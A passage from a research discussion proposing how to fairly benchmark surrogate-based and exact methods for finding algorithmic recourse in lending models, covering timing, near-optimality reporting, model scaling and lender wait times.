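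A proper test would give both approaches the same models, people, action sets, distance and hardware. The surrogate's time should include sampling, fitting, searching, checking the answer on the real model and any further attempts. The exact method's time should include building its program. At each point in time, researchers would report the share of all the people tested for whom the method has found a working change at most, say, 5 per cent farther away than the nearest one. An exact solver often finds a good change long before it proves that no better one exists, so its best answer so far should count even without that proof. Pal and colleagues plot heuristics in nearly this way, but they measure distance against the best change that any heuristic found, and they don't include AR on a LIME surrogate.

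The choice of models matters as much as the timing. Researchers should start with the smallest network or forest that predicts as well as larger ones, then increase its width, depth or number of trees until the exact solver no longer finishes. They would also need to know how long a lender can wait. At 60 seconds per applicant, one computer would need about a week to process 10,000 refused applicants, and 100 computers would need less than two hours. Sixty seconds is too slow for a website that answers while the customer waits, but probably fast enough for letters or a yearly audit.
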